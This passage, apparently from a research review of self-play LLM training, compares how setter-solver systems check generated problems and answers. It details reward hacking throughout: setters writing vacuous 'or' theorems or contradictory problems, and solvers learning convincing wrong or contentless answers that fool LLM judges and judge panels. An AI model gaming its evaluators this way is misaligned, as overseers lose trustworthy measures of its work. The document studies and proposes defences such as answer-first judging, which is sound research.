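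The setter probably produces "or" statements because they are true if any one of their parts is true. A setter that can't determine whether n² + n is always divisible by 4 can write "divisible by 4 or divisible by 2". The second part always holds, so the theorem is provable, but the solver has to work out which part to prove. Adding more parts makes a theorem more likely to be true but makes it harder for the solver to find the part it can prove. Without the Guide, the setter produced more theorems that the solver could train on, but the solver proved fewer of the targets. An exact check of truth therefore doesn't prevent reward hacking if the reward is meant to measure usefulness.

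Bailey and colleagues compared methods by fitting a curve to the share of targets each one solved and estimating where it would level off. The estimated plateau for SGS was 7% higher than for the best reinforcement learning baseline, which used no generated theorems. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had also proved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family proved in four attempts per target.

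The comparison with the larger model is less impressive than it sounds, because the small model gets credit for every target it proved at any point in training, over about 1,600 attempts at each. This is evidence that SGS works well for proving a fixed list of theorems, but not that the small model is a better prover in general. The comparison with reinforcement learning is fairer, because both totals count proofs found during training.

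The Guide added little. The estimated final solve rate was 67.1% with it and 65.5% without it, and the estimate varied by about 1.1 points depending on which data points the researchers used. Basing each generated theorem on an unsolved target seems to have mattered more. A version with targets but no Guide clearly beat the baseline, while a version with neither did not.

The Guide's weights stay fixed during training. Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, read the generated theorems and revised the Guide's rubric to penalise the flaws they found. If the setter started producing a new kind of useless theorem, someone would probably have to notice it and revise the rubric again.

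### What formal checking leaves open

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies formal checking to programming. Its setter writes a specification, which states what inputs a program may receive and what must be true of its output. The solver writes the program in Rust, along with any proof steps the checker needs. The checker, Verus, then determines whether the program meets the specification for every permitted input, whereas ordinary test cases cover only the inputs someone chose.

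The setter writes a new specification at a given difficulty level. Its prompt includes earlier specifications labeled from "easy" to "impossible", based on the solver's pass rate, and its weights don't change. The solver trains on one verified program for each specification it has solved.

With a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised pass@1 on 78 programming problems to 36.8%, or 9.6 times the 3.8% it reached by training only on its verified solutions to the original problems. This baseline was unusually weak, since a method that only prompted a model scored 6.5%. When training started from a different set of problems, the method scored 25.3% and the baseline 11.0%, which is still a large gain and better evidence that the skill transfers.

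Verus never accepts a program that violates its specification, but it sometimes fails to verify a correct one, so Wilf and colleagues train only on accepted programs and do not penalise rejected ones. The same approach might suit a strict LLM judge that rejects many sound problems, though bad problems that the judge accepts would still be used for training.

The remaining weakness is the specification itself. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Wilf and colleagues filter out specifications that do not form a valid set of conditions, but a valid specification can still describe a useless program.

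Lean has a similar gap, because it accepts proofs of theorems whose assumptions contradict each other. For example, if a theorem assumes that x is greater than 3 and less than 2, any conclusion follows. A judge of ordinary mathematics problems should reject a problem with the same contradiction.

Formal checking also requires a person or model to write the problem in a formal language. SGS's targets came from a collection of human-written problems that a model had translated into Lean. Bailey and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 5,000 of these theorems, and it flagged about a third as impossible to prove. They had already removed the easiest theorems, so the share in the whole collection was probably lower. For problems that start out in ordinary language, a formal checker may only move the need for judgment to the translation step.

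### Answers taken from documents

In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), one model both sets and solves the problems. As setter, it reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. As solver, it sees only the question. A program compares the solver's answer with the one from the passage. Because this reference answer comes from a document, it doesn't depend on what the solver usually answers, whereas in R-Zero it does.

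In one example, the passage gives the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the distance from Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the setter generated a question about the Moon's diameter. Later, it generated one about the distance to a star as wide as the Sun, which is exactly covered by an alien moon the same size as ours, 374,000 km from its planet. The setter's answer was 149,600,000 km, the passage's figure for the distance from Earth to the Sun. The star is about 400 times as wide as the moon, so it must be about 400 times as far away, or roughly 149.7 million km. The setter's answer is the closest of the four options.

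But the passage confirms only the distance from Earth to the Sun. The setter had to write a new question with that answer, and nothing checks that it did so correctly. If it had put the moon at 187,000 km instead, the right answer would have been about 75 million km, which was also one of the options. The reference answer would still have come from the passage, but it would have been wrong. Documents protect against invented facts, but they don't guarantee that the reference answer is the right one for the question.

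SPICE gives an invalid question a reward of −0.1, but "invalid" here means only that the program can't parse it or that its format is wrong. A contradictory question in the right format counts as valid. Its reward depends on p, the share of the solver's eight answers that match the reference:

reward = exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

The reward is 1 when four answers match, 0.82 when two match and 0.04 when none do. As in D²Evo, this protects against wrong references that the solver never matches. It protects much less with multiple-choice questions. If a question is unanswerable without the passage and the solver picks one of the four options at random, the setter earns about 0.68 on average. The setter's instructions require the question to be solvable without the document, but this depends on the setter following them.

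SPICE raised the average score on eleven benchmarks by between 5.7 and 11.9 points across four base models. In a separate comparison with Qwen3-4B-Base, training with documents scored 43.9 and training without them scored 40.7. Changing the reward had at least as large an effect. Replacing it with one minus the pass rate lowered the full system's score from 44.9 to 40.7, which fits the concern that rewarding failure also rewards broken questions. These scores do not measure how many of the questions were sound.

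In an online summary of *SPICE* (2026), Liu calls the model's interaction with the documents "admittedly thin" and notes that the generated problems still come from human-written text. Liu adds that the setter could use a search engine instead of a fixed collection to ask about events after the model's training ended. Either way, the method is hard to apply to questions whose answers nobody has written down.

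### Agreement, and a solver that can reject questions

A system can also work without documents or a separate judge. *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with 500 human-written problems and has a model write more in the same style. As in R-Zero, the solver's most frequent answer becomes the label. Simple rules discard questions that are very long or short, or that closely resemble others. They also discard questions that contain words such as "image" and "graph", because the model can't see pictures. These rules take little compute, but they are crude. A ban on "graph" would exclude "At how many points does the graph of y = x² − 4 cross the x-axis?", which needs no picture.

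A difficulty filter then discards questions on which the solver's answers agree too much or too little. Fang and colleagues report that removing this filter leads to reward hacking. This makes sense because majority voting rewards the solver for agreeing with itself, which it can do by settling on one answer, right or wrong. But like R-Zero's filter, this one can let ambiguous questions through.

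SeRL raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 47.6 to 48.6 after one round of training and 52.6 after three. A single round of training on 7,500 problems with correct answers brought the score to 49.7. Majority voting can thus produce useful labels, but these results don't show that they are as good as correct answers.

Fang and colleagues also tested having the model grade its own answers using a written rubric. The Llama model's score fell to 32.7 after three rounds. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell much less, from 74.2 to 71.6, and the researchers suggest that larger models grade more accurately. The rubric method used a different training algorithm, so the grading may not explain the whole difference. Still, a small model's judgment of its own answers may well be less reliable than a vote among them.

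R-Quest keeps the majority vote for answers but adds a separate vote on whether the question makes sense. Li, Huang and colleagues first train the solver to return "INVALID" when a question is flawed, using these rewards:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer to a valid question, or "INVALID" for an invalid one | 1 |
| "INVALID" for a valid question | −0.5 |
| Any other wrong response | 0 |
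| No final answer | −0.1 |

The penalty only partly discourages the solver from rejecting every question it finds difficult. If the solver has no chance of finding an answer, rejecting the question yields a positive reward on average whenever the probability that the question is invalid exceeds one-third. In the training data, 59% of the questions were invalid, so a solver that rejected everything would have received an average reward of about 0.38 per question.

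The solver learned this from 1,943 of the R-Zero questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had labelled, and the same model supplied reference answers for the valid ones. In each later round, these examples make up 10% of the solver's training data so that it doesn't forget how to recognise flaws. R-Quest therefore needs a strong model before the setter-solver loop begins, while VHG needs one throughout.

During the loop, the solver gives nine responses to each new question. If five or more are "INVALID", the setter's reward is one half minus the share of "INVALID" responses, so six rejections give a reward of −0.17 and nine give −0.5. If the question passes, the solver answers it ten more times, and the setter earns a reward for moderate agreement, provided the question also passes the novelty check.

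A question that the solver rejects unanimously gets a lower reward than one it narrowly rejects, which is not the case under VHG's gate. The setter can therefore learn to write sounder questions even from a group where every question fails.

After ten rounds, R-Quest averaged 51.92 on seven mathematics benchmarks, 5.75 points above the base model. R-Zero finished 11.57 points below it. Learning to recognise invalid questions had raised the score by only 0.90 points before the loop began, so most of the gain came from the loop.

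GPT-5.6-Sol also judged most of the questions valid: 88.0% in the first round and between 94.5% and 97.5% from the fourth round onwards. The solver had learned from GPT-5.6-Sol's labels, so these figures may partly reflect standards and mistakes that the two models share.

On 297 held-out questions, the tenth-round solver rejected 86% of the invalid ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on valid and invalid questions, was 72.9%, so it accepted only about 60% of the valid ones. These rates resemble DeepSeek-R1's in the test by Shen and colleagues, although the questions were different. Rejecting 40% of the valid questions may be acceptable because a setter can easily replace them, but it would be more of a problem if most of the rejected ones were hard. Li, Huang and colleagues measured these rates with one response per question, so the vote of nine may be more accurate.

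R-Quest's answers are much less reliable than its questions. In round ten, the majority answer was right for only 54.7% of the valid questions in a sample, yet the solver had its best mathematics score that round. A system can evidently keep improving when many of its labels are wrong, at least when most of its questions are valid.

### Judges that train with the other models

R-Quest's validity judge is the solver itself, so it changes as the solver trains. When Li, Huang and colleagues kept the validity judge fixed, the best mathematics average over five rounds was 49.93 instead of 51.64. That was slightly below the 50.27 they got with no validity check, though a difference this small could easily be chance.

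The argument for training a judge is that a fixed one can't keep up with the solver and setter. The solver's answers may come to differ in ways the judge can't detect, and the setter may find flaws the judge never learns to catch. But a judge that learns from its own verdicts can reinforce its mistakes. If it prefers long answers, for example, it will label them as better and learn that preference more strongly. R-Quest limits this risk by returning to questions with fixed labels.

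Multi-Agent Evolve has no such safeguard. Its setter, solver and judge share the same weights, so training in any role changes all three. The judge earns its own reward only for producing exactly one score that a program can read. Its written rubric scores unsolvable or contradictory questions 1 to 3 out of 10, ambiguous ones 4 to 7 and clear ones 8 to 10, but the judge's reward doesn't depend on whether it applies the rubric correctly.

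When Chen, Wang and colleagues stopped training the judge role, the average across 22 benchmarks fell from 59.87 to 57.24. The researchers describe judges that produced several scores or put them in the wrong place, and the system then often fell back on a neutral score. Training may have helped simply by making the scores readable, so the drop isn't evidence that it made the judge more accurate.

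Even without training in the solver role, the model averaged 57.79, 2.46 points above its starting score. Because the roles share weights, practice at writing and judging questions may have improved its problem-solving. That practice may also have improved its formatting, which affected the score because the benchmark grader read only the text between the answer tags.

J-Zero has a better-defined safeguard. Its judge is a reward model that scores answers to open-ended requests as well as mathematics problems. Chu and colleagues train it on pairs of answers in which the way they were produced, not the judge's own score, determines which one counts as better. There are two kinds of pairs:

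- The solver and the setter answer the same task, and the solver's answer counts as better because only the solver trains to answer well.
- The solver answers a task directly and also through smaller subtasks, which the setter chooses and whose answers it combines. The combined answer counts as better.

Neither assumption always holds. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers and excluded ties. It preferred the solver's answer to the setter's in 87.9% of comparisons in the first iteration and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder for both. It preferred the combined answer in 21.1% of comparisons in the first iteration, more than half from the fourth iteration, and eventually 70% to 80%.

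The judge trains on equal numbers of both kinds, so only about 55% of its first training pairs matched Claude's preferred order. Starting with the first kind and adding the second once the solver had improved would probably have trained the judge better.

Even so, the judge did not seem to drift. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, an independent test in which a reward model picks the better of two answers, rose from 92.61% to 93.95% during training. Among the difficulty levels, the largest gain was 4.77 points, on pairs where the worse answer had the more elaborate style. This is fairly good evidence that the judge was not simply learning to favour polished writing.

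Training the judge also helped the solver. With Qwen3-4B-Base, J-Zero averaged 54.38 on tasks with checkable answers and 20.81 on open-ended tasks, compared with 52.72 and 16.37 when the judge was frozen. Both versions progressed similarly for three iterations. The version with the frozen judge then levelled off, while the full version kept improving through the tenth. Training a smaller judge produced gains of 0.56 and 2.75 points over freezing it.

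J-Zero's judge started as an off-the-shelf 8-billion-parameter reward model, which R-Zero did not have. With this judge frozen, J-Zero still scored about 3 points higher than R-Zero on tasks with checkable answers, so some of its advantage came from the judge's earlier training.

J-Zero's main weakness is that it checks tasks only for format and repetition, so the setter can earn a high reward by writing impossible tasks. J-Zero then trains the solver on the tasks whose answers vary most in score. This should exclude many tasks where all the answers are equally bad, but only after the setter has been rewarded for writing them.

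### The methods compared

"Outside help" in this table means the main data, models and tools a system needs beyond the models it trains as setter and solver.

| Method | Check on the problem | Source or check of the answer | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGS | A proof shows that the theorem is true, and the Guide scores its relevance and clarity | Lean checks every proof | Lean, 3,323 target theorems, and GPT-4.1 mini outputs that taught the Guide its format |
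| Propose, Solve, Verify | A filter checks that the specification is a valid set of conditions | Verus checks the program against the specification | Verus and specifications translated from human-written problems |
| SPICE | Format only | The setter takes it from a document | 20,000 documents |
| SeRL | Rules on wording, length and overlap, and a range of agreement | Majority vote | 500 human-written problems |
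| R-Quest | Majority of nine solver responses, plus the novelty check | Majority vote among ten further answers | 1,943 training questions labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol |
| Multi-Agent Evolve | The judge's quality score must be at least 0.7 | The judge scores the solver's answer | 967 existing questions without answers in the best version, or 16 that the model wrote itself in another |
| J-Zero | Format and repetition only | The judge scores the solver's answer | A pretrained reward model |

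## Can a judge be fooled when it has no trusted answer to compare with?

VHG's judge has to assess the setter's solution without a trusted answer. Its prompt includes the seed problem's solution, which is usually reliable but answers a different question.

As in *VerifyBench*, judges do much worse without a trusted answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's balanced accuracy on 500 pairs was 91.9% with a reference answer and 64.5% with neither a reference nor background knowledge. These figures are for ordinary mistakes, but a model in training can also learn which mistakes the judge accepts. Researchers have mostly tested this with solvers, which earn a reward when a judge accepts their answers.

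### Training on a model's own verdicts

The most encouraging results come from Simonds and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A frozen copy of the same model marked each solution "correct" or "incorrect" without an answer key. They showed the judge only the text inside the answer tags, so that persuasive commentary from the solver wouldn't influence it.

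This restriction did not stop the solver from learning to exploit three of the four judge prompts the researchers tried. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers under every prompt. It later rejected far fewer under the three less explicit prompts, and the solver's reward rose above its real score.

With the most explicit prompt, the judge remained reliable, and the solver improved by about 20% over its starting score, as did a solver rewarded by an exact program. But the researchers found that prompt by trial and error, and they could see which prompts failed because a program can check the arithmetic, whereas someone writing a judge prompt for general mathematics has no such program.

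The same approach also worked on integrals. On simple integrals, the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates were both about 10%, and the solver still improved, although the false-positive rate rose gradually during training. In a closed loop, where the model also wrote its own practice integrals, the model scored 43% on the qualifying exam of the 2025 MIT Integration Bee. Simonds and colleagues describe this as an 8% improvement over the base model and note that it beat GPT-4o's 42%, but a one-point lead means little on an exam with only 20 problems.

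A judge can help a solver that is better at the task than the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, the score of a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason rose from 50% to 67%. This probably works because checking a proposed answer by differentiating it is much easier than finding the answer.

### A hidden audit

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found a much larger failure on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and then judged them without a reference answer. The model was then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) on questions where it had accepted one answer and rejected another, which made answers like the accepted one more likely and answers like the rejected one less likely. The main experiments ran two rounds of this process.

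Zhou deliberately lowered the solver's accuracy, without changing the questions, by turning off its reasoning mode and having it return only a final answer and a short trace of its working. The solver then answered about 21% of the test questions correctly, compared with about 93% when it can work them out properly.

To measure the judge's errors, Zhou compared the solver's final answers on 1,319 test questions with the correct ones. The judge never saw the correct answers, and the reward didn't use them. If the judge's pass rate rose while the share of exact matches stayed the same, the judge must have been accepting more wrong answers.

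Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. After training, the solver got 202 of every 1,000 answers right and the judge accepted 938, so the judge must have accepted at least 736 of the 798 wrong answers.

Most of this gap existed before training. The judge accepted 716 of every 1,000 answers when only 209 were right, a gap of 51 percentage points. Training added another 23 points. The experiment therefore shows that the judge was very lenient from the start and that the solver learned to exploit this leniency further.

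Either the answers or the judge could have changed, since one model played both roles. Zhou tested this by having the original, untrained judge grade answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, so the answers had become more convincing. The later wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

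A control experiment showed that the judge's reward had widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy. Zhou repeated the training with the same data and algorithm but rewarded exact matches instead of the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap changed by less than 1 point. With the judge's reward, the pass rate had risen by 14 points on the comparable measure while accuracy stayed flat.

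The inflation does not occur in every run. When Zhou used Gemma-3-12B as both solver and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. A single run without inflation is therefore weak evidence that the judge is safe.

An audit like this needs correct answers, which generated problems lack. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

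### How large can the gap be?

Let A be the solver's true accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The judge's pass rate is

pass rate = A × t + (1 − A) × f

Subtracting A gives the gap between judged and true accuracy:

gap = (1 − A) × f − A × (1 − t)

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts right answers that it rejects. The gap is at most 1 − A, which it reaches when the judge accepts every answer, so that f and t are both 1.

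Before training, the figures in Zhou's main experiment were A = 0.209, t = 0.964 and f = 0.651. The first term is 0.791 × 0.651, or 0.515, and the second is 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.008. The gap is therefore 0.507, which matches the measured value. It could have been at most 0.791 before training, and it reached 0.735 after training.

| Solver and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
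|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% (one run) |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM-Plus (altered GSM8K questions), full reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | Not reported |

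The bound follows almost directly from the fact that a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. Because the table uses accuracy from before training, the bound can fail only if accuracy falls during training. The experiments do show how close the gap comes to its limit.

The third row shows why strong solvers on easy tasks are a poor test of a judge. The judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but the gap is only 8.6 points because there were few wrong answers to accept. If a solver is right 95% of the time, a judge that approves everything overstates the solver's accuracy by only 5 points.

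The same arithmetic applies to a setter if A is the share of its pairs that are sound. In Lai and colleagues' integration experiments, the valid share rose from 30.6% to 75.5%. A judge that accepted everything would have overstated validity by 69 points at the start and by about 25 at the end. A setter that writes general mathematics problems may well start from a similarly low share, in which case a judge that accepts unsound pairs could greatly overstate validity.

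### Larger judges and a panel

Perhaps the solver had only learned the weaknesses of one small judge. To find out, Zhou had other models grade the same answers, without training the solver against them. A panel of three models from different developers also graded them, and an answer passed only if all three accepted it. The table gives the share of wrong answers accepted in one run:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
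|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The larger Qwen models did better than the 4-billion-parameter one but still accepted most of the wrong answers. The panel accepted 65% on average across three runs. In its best run it accepted 55%, barely fewer than Llama accepted alone.

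A panel works well only if its members make different mistakes. If the three judges' errors after training had been independent, the panel would have accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or 47%, of the wrong answers. The same calculation for before training gives 24%, but the panel actually accepted 44%, so the judges evidently tended to accept the same wrong answers.

Adding judges helps much less when the same features mislead all of them. Suppose half of all wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. If their errors were independent, a panel that requires all three to agree would accept 12.5% of wrong answers. But all three judges accept a convincing wrong answer 73% of the time, so the panel accepts 36.5% of wrong answers overall. If training then makes every wrong answer convincing,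 the panel accepts 73%.

Rewarding the solver for satisfying the whole panel raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. What the solver learned also worked on Qwen3-14B, a judge not used in the reward, which went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%.

Judges also make overlapping mistakes without such training. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one judge made on HealthBench, a set of health questions. Three LLM judges repeated those errors in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Across the study's datasets, the three judges' median verdict never beat the best single judge.

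Using a judge from a different model family than the solver can still help. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that models were more useful as judges of other families' answers than of their own. The more a solver's answers resembled the judge's, the more wrong answers the judge accepted. This is compatible with Zhou's results, in which the Llama judge's false-positive rate rose the least among the five judges. Even with a judge from another family, the solver can still learn during training to give wrong answers that both families accept.

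In VHG, the setter (a Qwen model) and its judge (DeepSeek V3.2) come from different families. But the setter first learned from examples that another DeepSeek model had written, which may have made its solutions look more like the judge's own. Lai and colleagues did not test whether this affected the judge.

### Making the judge answer first

A judge can still be fooled when it is told to work out the answer itself. Zhou used a prompt that told the judge to solve the problem before scoring and to reject when uncertain, and the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained solver's wrong answers.

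Requiring the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the solver's, and to accept the solver's answer only if the two matched, had a much larger effect. The judge could see the solver's answer throughout. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, and the judge's own answers were right 97% of the time.

Suppose a solution gives 24 as the number of square divisors of 10!, when the right answer is 30. A judge that reads the solution before solving the problem may find each line reasonable and approve it, but if the judge has already written 30 as its own answer, it has to reject the 24, however well the solution reads.

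The 1.2% comes from a sample of 128 questions with about 90 wrong answers, so it represents roughly one mistake. Zhou's larger test gives firmer evidence. It used a stricter version of the same idea, in which the judge solved all 1,319 test questions without seeing the solver's answers. The judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers before training and 1.0% after, while accepting 97% of right ones.

Some of the improvement may come from extra computation rather than from the order of the steps. Zhou limited the ordinary judge to 256 tokens and asked for its score before its explanation, which left it little room to reason. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that solved the problems itself had 2,048 tokens and its reasoning mode turned on. Giving both judges equal room to reason would show more clearly how much committing to an answer first contributes.

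There is separate evidence that reasoning alone does not stop a judge from being influenced by what it has already read. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight judges shifted their ratings when the prompt included scores from supposed earlier evaluations. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, which the researchers tried with only one model on one task, made the shift 48% larger. A score is a different kind of influence from a worked solution, but a judge that reasons after seeing either one can end up justifying it.

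The answer-first method also prevented the inflation when used as a training reward. Zhou repeated the GSM8K training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the solver's answer. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The solver's accuracy stayed flat, so the training didn't teach it much. With Gemma as the solver, Zhou tried the method in three runs and none showed inflation, although one of those had shown none with the ordinary judge either.

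Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined 24 default judge configurations from eight widely used evaluation frameworks. None required the judge to commit to its own answer before seeing the one it was grading, and nine included an instruction to work through the problem step by step with that answer already in view.

VHG's judge is closer to those nine, because it gives verdicts without stating its own answer. The solver's training data passes a weak version of the answer-first test, since the pass-rate band excludes problems whose reference answer the solver never matched, but the setter's reward doesn't require a match.

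### Problems too hard for the judge

A judge that answers first can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Suppose it solves a share s of the problems on which the shown answer is wrong, and reaches its own answers independently. It gives a wrong answer to the remaining 1 − s, and only some of those will match the wrong answer it is checking. Therefore

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − s

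With s at 93%, the limit is 7%. The measured rate of about 1% is lower because two wrong answers to the same question usually differ. Zhou also uses the limit to test whether a judge is working independently. The judge told to solve the problem first accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, about ten times the limit, so the answers it was shown must have influenced its verdicts.

The limit offers little protection when the judge cannot solve the problem. If s is 10%, the false-positive rate could in principle reach 90%. The judge will also reject most sound pairs, because it accepts a right answer only when it finds that answer itself.

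This matters a great deal for a setter that earns a reward for difficulty. If VHG used an answer-first judge, the average reward for a sound pair would be the judge's chance of solving the problem multiplied by the solver's failure rate. The figures below are invented:

| Judge's chance of solving it | Solver's pass rate | Average reward for a sound pair |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.38 |
| 80% | 30% | 0.56 |
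| 50% | 10% | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0% | 0.10 |

The setter would get the most reward for problems that the judge can solve and the solver usually can't. It would get little reward for problems beyond the judge's ability. If the judge is no better than the solver, the reward becomes s × (1 − s), which is highest when both succeed half the time. Huang and colleagues used the same quantity to justify R-Zero's reward.

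A setter could also earn more reward by supplying wrong references on hard problems. Suppose the judge and the solver each solve a problem 10% of the time but make the same tempting mistake 40% of the time. A setter that supplies the right answer earns an average reward of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, while one that supplies the tempting wrong answer earns 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

Two sets of experiments show that answering first can backfire in this way. In one, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, and Zhou measured how much a judge overrated the programs it selected. When Qwen3-1.7B was also the judge, committing to its own solution first increased the overrating from 59 points to 64, because most of its solutions were wrong. Answering first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overrating from 38 points to 23, and a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 8-billion-parameter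 one.

Gozel found the same limit with a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. A search generated programs in batches of eight, scored them using both visible tests and the judge's rating, and built each new batch from the best two. Hidden tests then showed which programs were correct. On a task about merging overlapping or touching intervals, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored highly but failed the hidden tests. A typical program merged the intervals 1–2 and 3–4, which don't touch, and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks.

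When the judge committed to its own program first, the number of such failures fell to zero in both runs. On a second task, reading durations written as text, the counts for the two runs rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own program wrongly accepted malformed durations. In one of the two runs, the search ended with programs that got exactly the same score on the hidden tests as the judge's program.

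The success on the first task may have been partly luck. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so another run might have committed it to a wrong program. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it all three times, and even without answering first it accepted only four bad programs out of 96. Gozel therefore suggests asking a judge to solve a sample of the tasks before relying on it, which cost pennies here. The tests covered only four small tasks, so they are better evidence that the failure can happen than of how often it happens.

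A judge that answers first also can't take advantage of problems being easier to check than to solve. GPT-4o was a useful judge of integrals even though it scored only 42% on the exam. If it had accepted only answers that matched its own, it would have rejected many correct ones. Similarly, a judge might be able to follow a clear worked solution to a generated problem without being able to find it. Answering first therefore suits problems that the judge can reliably solve, but for harder problems it still has to check the setter's reasoning.

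### From solvers to setters

These experiments trained or selected models that answer questions, whereas VHG trains a model that writes them. Some of the differences probably make it easier for a setter to fool the judge. A solver has to answer the question it receives, but a setter also chooses the question and can drift towards topics that the judge checks badly. Also, in Zhou's training, an accepted wrong answer received no more reward than an accepted right one, while in VHG a wrongly accepted pair usually receives more than a sound one.

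Other differences favour VHG's judge. The judge, DeepSeek V3.2, is far larger than the 4-billion-parameter setter it checks, while Zhou's solver and main judge were the same model. The setter also has to supply a full solution, which gives the judge more steps to check for errors than a short trace does. Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences.

The low accuracy in Zhou's main experiment was artificial, so the 74-point gap should not be taken as typical. With full reasoning, the gap on grade-school questions was 9 to 13 points. But low accuracy also occurs naturally on hard tasks. When Qwen3-1.7B reasoned normally about recent programming problems, about 30% of its programs were correct. When it judged its own programs, it accepted 45% of the wrong ones, before any training against that judge. A setter that has just begun to write difficult problems is probably closer to this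 case than to a strong solver on GSM8K.

A judge that answers first still has to check separately that the problem makes sense. If the setter asks for the area of an impossible right triangle with sides of 6, 8 and 12 and gives 24 as the answer, a judge that uses only the legs will also get 24 and accept the pair. Their matching answers can confirm only that they solved the problem in the same way.

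## Which flaws in a judge does training find first?

A judge with no reference answer can accept wrong answers because they look plausible. Earlier tests found that many answer-checking judges accept some answers that are empty or have no mathematical content, even though these judges should be harder to fool because they only have to compare the solver's answer with a trusted one. A solver trained against such a judge can learn to give these answers instead of solving the problem.

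Knowing what a judge wrongly accepts isn't enough to predict what a solver will learn. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with two small judges. One was an off-the-shelf model, and the other was a copy fine-tuned to check answers. Both judged only answers that a rule-based program had rejected. On a labelled test, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the judge recognised from 49% to 62% and made its acceptances more reliable. But after about 450 training steps, the solver learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge. Its reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell, and training collapsed. The solver never learned to exploit the off-the-shelf judge, although that judge also accepted many contentless answers in tests.

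### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) argue in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that training can reinforce a flawed pattern only when the solver produces it and the judge accepts it. They multiply the rates of these two events to get the pattern's exposure, which they express as the number of rewards it earns per training step.

Suppose each step has 256 responses. A pattern that the solver produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 61% of the time earns about 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern that the solver produces 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The second pattern has the higher false-positive rate, but training rewards the first more often.

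To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO against seven judges. The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each, and the judge's verdict was the only reward. A separate program checked the answers to show when the judge was wrong. The researchers tracked 14 families of contentless answers, most of them taken from tests by Huang, Zeng and colleagues.

The untrained solver almost never gave contentless answers. It produced 19 in 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded one only about every 36 steps. The researchers therefore seeded the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the solver on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by contentless ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of these examples, and the shares rotated across three versions of the solver. The same pattern could then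 be rare in one run and common in another with the same judge, which separates the effect of frequency from that of the judge's leniency.

Before training, the researchers sampled 4,000 responses from each solver on each set of problems to measure how often it produced each pattern. They also gave each judge the seeded answers on 471 problems to measure how often it accepted them.

### Which patterns the solver exploited

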